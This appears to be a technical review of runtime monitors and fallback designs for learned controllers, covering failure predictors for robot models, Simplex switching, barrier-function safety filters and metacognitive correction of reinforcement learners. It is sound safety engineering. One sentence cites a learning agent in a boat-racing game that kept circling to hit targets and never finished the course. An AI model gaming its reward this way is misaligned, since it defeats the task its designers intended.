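A second model can learn to predict failures directly from examples. Many such models use the component's internal signals, which may reveal problems that neither the input nor the output shows. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how, in a landing network, an image may look valid and the network may answer confidently even though the internal features that a sound answer depends on are absent.

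*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failures in vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The small network takes the signals from the model's last layer and outputs a failure score at each step. It is trained on complete runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.

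The alarm threshold comes from a version of conformal prediction that treats a whole run as one example. The researchers record how the score changes during successful runs and set a limit above the usual curve. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the chance of any false alarm during it stays below a chosen level. Neighbouring frames can be similar without breaking this guarantee, because only whole runs need to be exchangeable. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its threshold from successful runs.

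The team tested the detector on three models in simulation and measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On tasks the detector had not been trained on, its simpler version averaged 78 per cent. The best alternative, which compared the model's internal signals with stored successes and failures, averaged 74 per cent. The detector added less than a millisecond to each decision.

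The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm, running each of 13 tasks 60 times, and the simpler version again did best. In the failed runs they illustrate, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or dropped the object. An alarm that late can stop the robot from continuing but cannot prevent the original mistake.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFECAST* that this kind of detector becomes less reliable when clutter, new objects or reworded instructions make real runs differ from the calibration runs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a real robot arm controlled by the model π0, the original detector scored 0.41. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed.

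The team then added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still worse than always predicting failure. With a related model, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. These figures are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might score higher.

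An error predictor is itself a learned component, so engineers have to establish trust in it too. For this reason, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) don't use neural detectors in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They use a fixed formula to calculate how close the current operating conditions are to recorded ones, and treat the system as outside its operational design domain when the closeness falls below a threshold. The formula always gives the same result for the same data, which makes it easier to check.

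### Disagreement

A monitor can compare the component's answer with answers from other models. Shakarian describes a method that trains many networks of different designs on the same task and learns which disagreements indicate an error in the main network. Networks that share training data may share mistakes. If those data contain no long morning shadows, all the networks may misplace the centreline in the same way, and the monitor will find no disagreement.

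A single model can also give conflicting answers. Many robot controllers are partly random, so they can generate different plans for the same scene. This variety is often harmless, since a robot may be able to pick up a cup from the side or from above. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy, which is low when the plans cluster around a few clear options and high when they are scattered. Their detector raises an alarm only when the plans are scattered and recent camera images are unfamiliar, which helps it ignore new situations that the robot can handle.

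Across three simulated and two real tasks, the detector caught 91 per cent of failures and gave no alarm in 65 per cent of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger the alarm, the detector caught every failure, but only 5 per cent of successful runs passed without an alarm.

Römer and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms in successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. The proof does not cover the type of threshold that gave the 91 per cent result. With a threshold the proof covers, the detector caught 72 per cent of failures and raised no alarm in 84 per cent of successful runs. They offer no guarantee about missed failures, because that would require examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect.

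In the *SAFE* experiments, generating ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by comparing plans that the robot has already made. A robot typically plans many steps ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. The new plan should roughly match the unused part of the old one, so persistent mismatches suggest that the model is failing. The detector raises an alarm when it finds such mismatches or when the model's internal signals are far from those produced by its training data.

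The more useful sign depended on the task. When one model handled blocks, plan mismatch scored 0.95 and unusual internal signals scored 0.73, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of failures from successes. When the same model worked with a drawer, the scores were 0.62 and 0.69. The combined detector scored 0.81 on blocks and 0.68 on the drawer, so using both signs protected against choosing the wrong one but did worse on blocks than plan mismatch alone.

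### Outputs that break known rules

Some tasks have rules that a monitor can check without training. In vision-based landing, a network marks points on the runway in a camera image, and the software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The runway's true dimensions are known, so correctly marked points must be consistent with them.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check that aircraft use for satellite navigation. Each point that the network marks on the runway supplies two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the image. Four runway corners therefore supply eight measurements, two more than are needed to find the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the marked points, then calculates where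 the corners should appear from that viewpoint. The gaps between the calculated and marked points are called residuals, and large residuals trigger an alarm. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No plausible aircraft position could fit both that mistake and the correctly marked points, so the residuals were large.

This check can miss errors that are consistent with one another. If the network shifts all the points as a sideways movement of the aircraft would, the software calculates a wrong position with small residuals. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a protection level, a bound on the error that could remain after the check passes. The system can compare this bound with the largest error that is safe for the landing.

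### Three monitors on a landing approach

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an error if the network missed the runway, outlined it inaccurately or marked one that was not there. This happened in 20.2 per cent of the test images.

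The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation fit a standard landing approach. The image-properties monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail and the randomness of the pixels, and rejects images whose values are extreme compared with the training set. The internal-signals monitor stores the ranges of the network's final signals during correct detections and rejects results whose signals fall outside those ranges. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all test images.

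| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors but rejected 39 per cent of the correct results. The operating-conditions monitor rejected 20.5 per cent of all images and caught errors in 4.6 per cent of all images, barely better than the 4.1 per cent or so expected from rejecting the same number at random. The image-properties monitor was also barely better than chance, catching errors in 4.1 per cent of images against an expected 3.9 per cent. The internal-signals monitor caught errors in 4.0 per cent, nearly twice the 2.1 per cent expected by chance. Only this monitor uses information from the network itself, so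 the result supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that unusual conditions are a poor guide to errors.

The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images with fog, blur, excess brightness or noise. Under the mildest noise, the network made errors on 31.9 per cent of images. The image-properties monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting almost every image. The internal-signals monitor caught errors on 3.9 per cent of images. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor relies on the network's own signals, which the noise also disturbs. Under moderate frosted blur, however, the image-properties monitor caught errors on 6.0 per cent of images and missed them on 32.7 per cent.

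The researchers recommend using the monitors in sequence, so that the internal-signals monitor receives only images that have passed the other two. They also conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Why detecting an error may not lead to a better answer

Even an accurate alarm does not supply the correct answer. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) explains why, using the example of a network that labels cars by make and country. A car labelled both "Toyota" and "US" breaks a rule in the example, so the monitor treats the Toyota label as a likely error.

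Suppose the network labels 100 cars as Toyotas and is right about 80 of them. The monitor flags 20 of the 100, which turn out to be eight Toyotas, six Dodges and six Fords. The label is wrong for 60 per cent of the flagged cars, compared with 20 per cent of the whole group, so the rule is a good error detector. If the system discards the flagged labels, 72 of the remaining 80 are right, and precision (the share of labels that are correct) rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Shakarian and colleagues prove a general formula for this gain:

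change in precision = (share flagged / share not flagged) × (error rate among flagged labels − overall error rate).

Here it gives (0.2/0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1. The cost is that the system no longer identifies eight real Toyotas.

Now suppose the system relabels all 20 flagged cars as Dodges. Only six of the new labels are right, compared with eight of the old ones, because "Toyota" was still the most likely single answer for these cars even though it was usually wrong. The change also lowers precision for Dodges. If the network had already labelled 50 cars as Dodges and was right about 45, precision falls from 90 per cent to 73 per cent (51 out of 70).

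The theorem on reclassification covers this second kind of harm. It states that relabelling cannot raise the new label's precision if the share of flagged items that belong to that label is no higher than the label's existing precision. In the example, 30 per cent of the flagged cars are Dodges, well below 90 per cent. Relabelling can still improve overall accuracy. If ten of the flagged cars were Dodges and eight were Toyotas, relabelling would lower the precision of the Dodge label, but the system would get two more cars right.

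Shakarian points out that the theorem applies to simple relabelling, and that an alarm can instead trigger a slower and more thorough process. A vehicle can also slow down or hand control to a fallback, neither of which requires the monitor to produce the right answer.

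## How does control pass to a fallback, and when is that safe?

A handover is safe only if it happens while the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. A car approaching an obstacle, for example, must start braking before the remaining distance falls below its stopping distance. Most designs that guarantee this derive from the Simplex architecture of Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues.

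### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system contains an unverified controller, a fallback and a decision module. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine because it performs better. The fallback is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do. The decision module repeatedly checks whether the system would stay safe under the unverified controller and switches to the fallback if it would not. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to engineers who wanted to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

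Only the fallback and the decision module need a proof. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that this proof holds whatever the main controller does. It gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes, for example when they retrain a network. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller, because they see runtime assurance as a supplement to that confidence, not a substitute.

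*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects a machine only against faults in the unverified controller. If both controllers share a computer, a crash or an overload can disable the fallback too. Nesti and colleagues address this by splitting one chip into two isolated compartments. One runs the neural network, while the other handles the sensors and actuators and runs the decision module and fallback. If the network's output arrives late, the fallback can act without it. They tested this design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback contained the network's unsafe behaviour in both.

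### When the switch must happen

Control must pass to the fallback while the system is still in the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep it within its safety limits. A system can leave this set before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The recoverable set depends on the fallback, so a car with worn brakes has a smaller one than the same car with new brakes.

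The switching rule is sound if, at each check, the decision module leaves the learned controller in charge only when the system will still be in the recoverable set at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in between. A system that starts in the recoverable set then never leaves it, because either the check passes and the state at the next check is recoverable, or the check fails and the fallback takes over from a state it can handle.

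Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

The decision module checks the car every 0.3 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole interval. It covers 6.1 m, reaches 20.9 m/s and then needs another 36.4 m to stop. The decision module must therefore switch to the fallback when the obstacle is about 42.5 m away.

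A decision module that switched to the fallback only when the obstacle was 33.3 m away could act too late. If it approved the learned controller at 40 m, the car could be 33.9 m from the obstacle at the next check and need 36.4 m to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s, whereas braking at the earlier check would have stopped it with 6.7 m to spare. Any delay in the brakes would add to the 0.3 seconds between checks. The calculation also assumes that the car measures speed and distance correctly and that a stationary car is safe.

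The margin of 9.2 m covers every command the learned controller might give. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common approach, in which engineers shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one time step. Hobbs and colleagues present a less cautious rule, in which the decision module predicts the state after one step of the proposed command and accepts the command only if that state is recoverable. If the learned controller proposed to hold 20 m/s, the car could continue until the obstacle was 39.3 m away. This rule works only if the command stays fixed until the next check and the prediction is accurate.

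Checks may also come at irregular times. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, assumes only that at least one check happens in every interval of a given length. It switches to the fallback when the robot could leave its safe region in less than two intervals. Otherwise, at least one full interval will remain at the next check.

### Finding the recoverable set

The braking formula gives the car's exact recoverable set because the example has only a speed and a distance. An aircraft's state includes its position, orientation, speeds and rates of turn, and engineers can rarely find an exact formula for its recoverable set. They use approximations that leave out some recoverable states but should never include an unrecoverable one.

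A Lyapunov function is a measure, similar to energy, that falls over time while the fallback is in control. If it starts below some level, it stays below it. Engineers look for the highest level at which every state still obeys the safety limits, and use the states below that level as the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a damped mass on a spring whose position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1. One Lyapunov function for it is

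V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Every state with V of 1 or less is recoverable. Checking a state takes a few multiplications, but the test rejects some recoverable states. For example, a mass at rest at x = 0.95 has a V of 1.08 and fails, although the fallback would bring it back without breaking either limit.

Early Simplex designers found such regions, which are ellipsoids, by solving sets of matrix inequalities. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* reports that they did this even for automated landing of an F-16. Designers compute the region before deployment, so the aircraft needs little computing power for the check. But the computation becomes intractable for systems with many variables, and the resulting region may be much smaller than the true recoverable set.

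The decision module can simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every check instead of storing a region. The state passes if the simulated fallback obeys all the limits and reaches a condition known to be safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Engineers then need to identify only a small safe region in advance, but the onboard computer must do more computation, and errors in the model build up over a long simulation. The computer also checks the path only at separate points, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

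This method allows an unverified fallback. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a complex planner can propose recovery paths as long as a verified checker tests each one. If the planner fails to produce a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check.

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state a system could reach given uncertainty about wind, friction and other vehicles, whereas a single simulation follows only one possible future. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates this set over a short period while a vehicle is driving, and switches to a safety controller if the set overlaps an obstacle or the set of states another vehicle could reach.

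The prediction period has to be long enough to reveal a collision while the car can still avoid it. In one second, the car in the braking example could travel 21.5 m, so a check covering only the next second would find no collision at 30 m, even though the car can no longer stop in that distance. Longer predictions take more computing time and are less precise, because the computer encloses the possible states in simple shapes that include some impossible ones, and these errors accumulate. If the calculation misses its deadline, the decision module has no valid result.

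### Safety filters

A Simplex system chooses between two commands, while a safety filter can choose any command the machine can carry out. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's proposal among those that keep the system in the recoverable set.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in the recoverable set and negative outside it. For the car, h can be the distance left over after stopping:

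h = d − v² / 12,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and 12 is twice the braking rate. The filter limits how fast h may fall. The usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. Hobbs and colleagues allow any steadily increasing function of h in place of γh, provided it is zero when h is zero.

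If the car's acceleration is u, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/6), and the condition becomes

u ≤ 6(γh/v − 1).

With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, a car 60 m from the obstacle has an h of 26.7 m and an acceleration limit of 2 m/s². If the learned controller commands 3 m/s², the filter reduces it to 2. At the same speed but 53.3 m from the obstacle, the car may not accelerate. At 43.3 m, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 m it must brake at the full 6 m/s². The filter does not alter a command to brake harder than necessary.

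With a single command, the filter only has to apply a limit. When it controls steering and braking together, it solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the barrier condition,

where u_des is the learned controller's proposal and u is the command the machine receives. If the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

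The guarantee requires that every state in the recoverable set have a permitted command. The car meets this requirement because full braking keeps h constant. If the designer instead used the distance d as h, the barrier condition would depend only on the present distance and speed, not on the acceleration command, so the filter could not enforce it.

A barrier function can also determine when to switch to the fallback. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) estimates the function's value one time step ahead and calculates an upper bound on the estimate's error. It uses both to check whether the system will still be recoverable.

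### Comparing filters with switches

Filters generally intervene earlier and more gently than switches. With γ at 1 per second, the filter starts to limit a request for 3 m/s² when the obstacle is 63.3 m away. The switch does nothing until 42.5 m and then brakes as hard as it can. Raising γ makes the filter act later, but its corrections become more abrupt. At 4 per second, it would start at 40.8 m. That is too late if the computer updates the command only every 0.3 seconds, so a filter also needs a margin for the time between updates.

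*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested switching and filtering on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. It combined each approach with two ways of checking safety, a region defined in advance and a simulation of the fallback. The approaching spacecraft's speed limit was 0.2 m/s plus about 0.4 m/s for every 100 m between the two spacecraft, with a separate limit of 10 m/s in each direction. The main controller ignored these limits, but all four combinations kept the spacecraft within them. The table shows average computing times over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest method.

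| Safety check | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Region defined in advance | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Simulated fallback | 11.31 | 13.33 |

The choice of safety check affected the computing time more than the choice between switching and filtering. The fallback was simulated only five seconds ahead, and a longer prediction would have widened the gap between the checks. The spacecraft was also an easy case for a region defined in advance, because its thrusters were strong enough to keep it within the speed limits from any permitted state.

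The switch that relied on simulation also chattered, alternating rapidly between the two controllers. This can wear out actuators and make a vehicle uncomfortable to ride in. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switches where computing power is scarce, and filters for physical tests and operational use if the computer can run them fast enough.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead list chattering as a weakness of filters. Both views can be right, because a filter's output changes smoothly in theory and Dunlap and colleagues' simulation had no sensor noise. On a real machine near the edge of the recoverable set, small fluctuations in the measurements can turn the filter's constraint on and off repeatedly. Jäger and colleagues add that the optimisation may have no solution when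 constraints conflict, and that its computing time is hard to bound when commands do not enter the equations linearly. Hobbs and colleagues agree that the optimisation may have no solution and recommend keeping a fallback ready for that case, so a practical filter may still need a switch.

Both methods are difficult to program by hand. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that its team wrote a Python framework for building them, partly because the more advanced filters were hard to scale and to move between systems.

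### Returning control to the learned component

The simplest rule returns control to the learned controller as soon as the switching condition no longer applies, but this can cause chattering, which is repeated switching between the two controllers. In the braking car example, the fallback takes over at 42.5 m and brakes for 0.3 seconds, which leaves the car 36.8 m from the obstacle at 18.2 m/s. At that speed, the switching distance is only 36.0 m, so the learned controller regains control. If it accelerates again, the fallback takes over at the next check. The car remains safe, but its passengers feel it alternately brake and accelerate.

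One way to limit repeated switching is to make the condition for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the condition for letting it stay in control. *SOTER* defines a smaller, safer region inside the safe region and returns control only when the system is in it. A larger inner region gives the learned controller more time in control, but brings the two boundaries closer together and makes repeated switching more likely.

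Another solution, known as latching, keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, the system that prevents F-16s from flying into the ground, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of terrain. Other systems return control after a fixed time or after a person has investigated.

Repeated switching can also make a machine unstable, even if each controller alone would keep it stable. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum time between switches, or by returning control only in a region where one Lyapunov function decreases under both controllers. However, neural networks rarely come with a proof that this second condition holds. The safety guarantee for a learned controller therefore depends on the decision module's continued checks after control returns.

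Neural Simplex, a 2020 variant, uses the fallback to improve the learned controller's performance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sending limited information from the verified controller to the neural one to reduce unnecessary handovers.

### Several fallbacks on a delivery robot

A fallback with a small recoverable set forces the decision module to switch early. Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving a wheeled delivery robot two fallbacks and calculating their recoverable sets for the path immediately ahead. The robot drove on a pavement and had to stay within 1 m of its path. Both fallbacks steered towards a point further along the path, one at up to 1 m/s and the other at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower one could recover from more states, but the faster one generally recovered sooner.

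Before deployment, the team divided the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges and used reachability analysis to find each fallback's recoverable set for each range. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable for every range it may meet. This region is at least as large as one that must cover all curvatures. The learned controller stays in charge as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. When none could, the last suitable fallback takes over, and the other may replace it later if that would speed up recovery.

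The team first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the regions. They reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of the path in every run, although the largest deviation was 0.98 m. With both fallbacks available, the main controller kept control until the robot was 0.44 m off the path on average, only a few centimetres more than with either fallback alone (0.41 m and 0.39 m).

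The equations did not include the real robot's wheel slip or motor delay. The team repeated the fault on circular paths and varied how far ahead the decision module predicted. The table combines the results for each fallback alone and for both together, at three curvatures.

| Prediction | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
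| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The rule kept every simulated run safe but failed in more than half of the interventions on the real robot. All three violations with the 0.5-second prediction happened when both fallbacks were available, and the team traced them to direct switches to the faster one. Only the 0.75-second prediction was safe in every configuration. The team chose these prediction times by experiment, and they propose including wheel slip and motor delay in the offline calculation to replace this tuning with a margin they could prove.

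They also tested a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, using a 0.6-second prediction. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the fallback intervened about once per run, for at most roughly a second. Jäger and colleagues say the system "guarantees physical safety" here, but three runs with an experimentally chosen margin cannot establish a guarantee. The timing results, from 81,749 decisions, are stronger. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control period.

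### Cooperation between learned and verified perception

A car cannot calculate its distance from an obstacle it has not detected, so Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, adds a second detector. This detector applies a fixed geometric method to data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers have proved that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. From this, the designers calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the lidar detector finds, the car brakes to a halt.

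The lidar detector has no lane information, so the car may stop for an object it would have passed safely. Synergistic Simplex lets the verified layer use the learned system's lane markings. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles in lanes further away. The verified layer can also send the learned planner the location of an obstacle it missed and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if the plan passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes.

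Safety engineers normally don't let a verified layer use unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee, that a failure of the learned obstacle detector alone cannot cause an unsafe action, still holds if lane detection is working and neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. Under the proof's conditions, the verified layer cannot use information from any earlier stage that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both layers.

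If lane detection and learned obstacle detection fail together, neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex guarantees safety, but Synergistic Simplex is riskier. If each fault has a 50 per cent chance of passing along each link between components, the probability of an unsafe action is 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 75 per cent with no verified layer. A joint failure is plausible in the car the team tested because one neural network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. The definition of independence excludes a link from one output to the other, but not a common cause such as a bad input.

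In driving-simulator tests with ten runs per design, the learned system was made to miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, which both add a verified layer, always stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only 10 per cent of the routes, Synergistic Simplex 70 per cent, and the learned system alone 100 per cent.

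The network in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so the team tested replanning in a different simulator. There, the car avoided an emergency stop and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has tested both directions of communication in one vehicle. The proof and experiments cover only stationary obstacles, although the guarantee extends to objects moving away from the car.

### Physical danger and low competence

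All these switches respond to physical danger. The decision module uses the machine's state, and sometimes the proposed command, to check whether the fallback could still recover. A competence monitor instead checks for signs that the learned component is failing, such as unfamiliar images or conflicting plans, and hands over control when it finds them. Only the check for physical danger provides the classical Simplex guarantee by itself.

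The proof for the danger check covers every command the learned controller could give, including a confident mistake on a familiar image. Suppose the car's network fails to recognise a stationary lorry and keeps accelerating. A danger check with a reliable distance measurement still switches to the fallback at 42.5 m. A competence monitor switches only if it detects the mistake; otherwise, the car can pass the last point at which the fallback could prevent a collision. In Dario and colleagues' landing test, three monitors together missed more than half of the network's errors. Conformal methods limit only false alarms, but a proof of safety needs a limit on missed errors. Bansal and colleagues also note that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but "do not provide deterministic safety guarantees".

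Even a correct competence alarm may come too late. If the car needs 33.3 m to stop and the monitor detects the network's mistake when the lorry is 25 m away, the fallback cannot stop the car in time. To guarantee a safe handover, engineers would have to prove that the monitor detects every dangerous error while the car can still recover.

Competence monitors remain useful because a danger check depends on a sufficiently accurate measurement of the machine's state. If TaxiNet's camera network were the only source of the aircraft's position, a wrong estimate would cause errors in both the controller and the danger check. A competence monitor might detect that the images were unfamiliar. It can also catch failures that break no safety limit, such as a robot carrying the wrong parcel. Nesti and colleagues based their switches on the machine's state and left monitors for uncertainty and unfamiliar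 inputs to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer beneath systems that use large general-purpose models, with alarm thresholds based partly on test results.

Engineers can combine the danger check and the competence monitor without weakening the safety proof, as long as either one can start the fallback on its own. The fallback is safe from every recoverable state, so the competence monitor may start it early for any reason. The monitor may also delay the return of control to the network. It must not be able to cancel a switch that the danger check has triggered, because a network that is wrong but appears competent could then keep control until the fallback can no longer recover.

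## Can the monitor correct the learner instead of replacing it?

Handing control to a fallback keeps a machine safe, but it gives up the performance that justified using a learned controller. The alternative is to leave the learned controller in charge and correct it. Most designs that do this use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a reward or reduce a penalty. The upper layer can change that penalty, how fast the controller learns, or the examples it learns from.

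### When the road becomes slippery

*Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that holds its target speed safely until the road becomes slippery. If the controller keeps pursuing that speed, it must either break its safety rules or obey them and never reach the target, in which case the car may wander without getting anywhere. Engineers cannot prepare a suitable target for every situation in advance, because they cannot foresee every change in the surroundings or every error in their model of the car.

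The design splits the problem between two layers. The lower layer uses reinforcement learning to find the policy with the lowest total cost. At each moment, the cost is

(x − r)ᵀQ(x − r) + uᵀRu,

where x is the car's state, r is the set-point (the state it should reach) and u is the command. Q holds a weight for each kind of error, and R holds the weight for control effort. Costs further in the future count for less.

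The lower layer does not consider the safety rules. The upper, metacognitive layer predicts whether the lower layer's policy will satisfy them. If a violation is likely, the upper layer changes Q, R or r, and the lower layer finds a new policy for the revised cost function. On the slippery road, the upper layer could lower the target speed.

### Turning safety rules into scores

The team writes the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", each applied over a stated interval. Engineers can combine rules with "and" and "or", and negate them with "not".

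Each rule has a robustness score, which is positive when the car obeys the rule and negative when the car breaks it. The size of the score is the margin by which the car obeys or breaks the rule. An "always" rule takes the lowest score its condition reaches during the interval, and an "eventually" rule takes the highest. Two rules joined by "and" take the lower of their scores.

Suppose a car returning to its line is 0.9, 0.6 and then 0.2 metres away at three successive checks. For the rule "always stay within 1 metre", the margins are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, so the score is 0.1. For "eventually come within 0.5 metres", the margins are −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, so the score is 0.3. The combined score for both rules is 0.1.

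"Eventually" rules matter because a car that never moves could satisfy many safety rules. Mustafa and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which a learning agent kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the course. Their design therefore includes a rule that the car must come close to its set-point within an expected time. If the car cannot do this, the set-point is too ambitious.

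### Predicting a violation

A robustness score describes a stretch of driving, but the upper layer has to act before the car breaks a rule. It uses a fitness function, which adds up expected future danger from the car's present state. If ξ is the lowest margin across all the rules at a given moment, that moment contributes

2 log(1 + 1/ξ).

A margin of 0.9 contributes 1.5, a margin of 0.1 contributes 4.8 and a margin of 0.01 contributes 9.2. Despite the name, lower fitness is better, and the fitness becomes infinite if the car breaks a rule.

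A state's fitness should equal the danger accumulated over the next short interval plus the fitness at the end of that interval. This links the states along a drive, so the team can estimate fitness for many states from one recorded drive. Driving the car from every possible state would be impractical. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each estimate an uncertainty, estimates the fitness of states between these.

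The upper layer can use the same relation to detect when conditions have changed. Suppose the model predicts a fitness of 5. Over the next second the car accumulates 3 units of danger, and the fitness at the end is 7. Together these make 10, twice the prediction. The upper layer adds up such mismatches over a short window and treats a large total as a sign that the model no longer fits the road.

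A change of conditions may be harmless, so the upper layer applies a second test before it intervenes. It compares the current fitness function with a library of fitness functions that engineers already consider safe. If the current one is close to any of these, the upper layer leaves the cost function unchanged. This avoids relearning a policy every time the road surface changes slightly.

### Searching for a new objective

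When both tests indicate danger, the upper layer searches for new weights and a new set-point. The search favors the acceptable setting closest to the old one, so that the car loses as little performance as possible.

The search uses safe Bayesian optimisation. A second Gaussian process estimates each untested setting's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. The search considers only settings whose pessimistic estimate meets a safety threshold. Among these, it tests the most uncertain setting that might be the best or show that further settings are safe. Each result reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the search needs few tests.

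Trying each setting on the road would still be slow and possibly dangerous. Mustafa and colleagues propose recording one drive with enough variation in the commands, then using the recording to reconstruct how the car would have moved under other policies. The computer can then reject an unsafe policy without applying it to the car.

The lower layer also reuses recorded data. During the recording, a fixed controller keeps the car stable while small random changes to its commands show how the car responds. A new setting changes only the penalty assigned to each recorded state and command. The computer doesn't need equations for the car's motion. It recalculates the penalties, solves a least-squares problem for an improved policy, and repeats this until the policy stops changing.

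However, the recording has to come from the new conditions, because data from a dry road don't show how the car responds on a slippery one. To collect the data the search needs, the car must vary its commands on the slippery road, when it has the least room for error.

### The lane-change simulation

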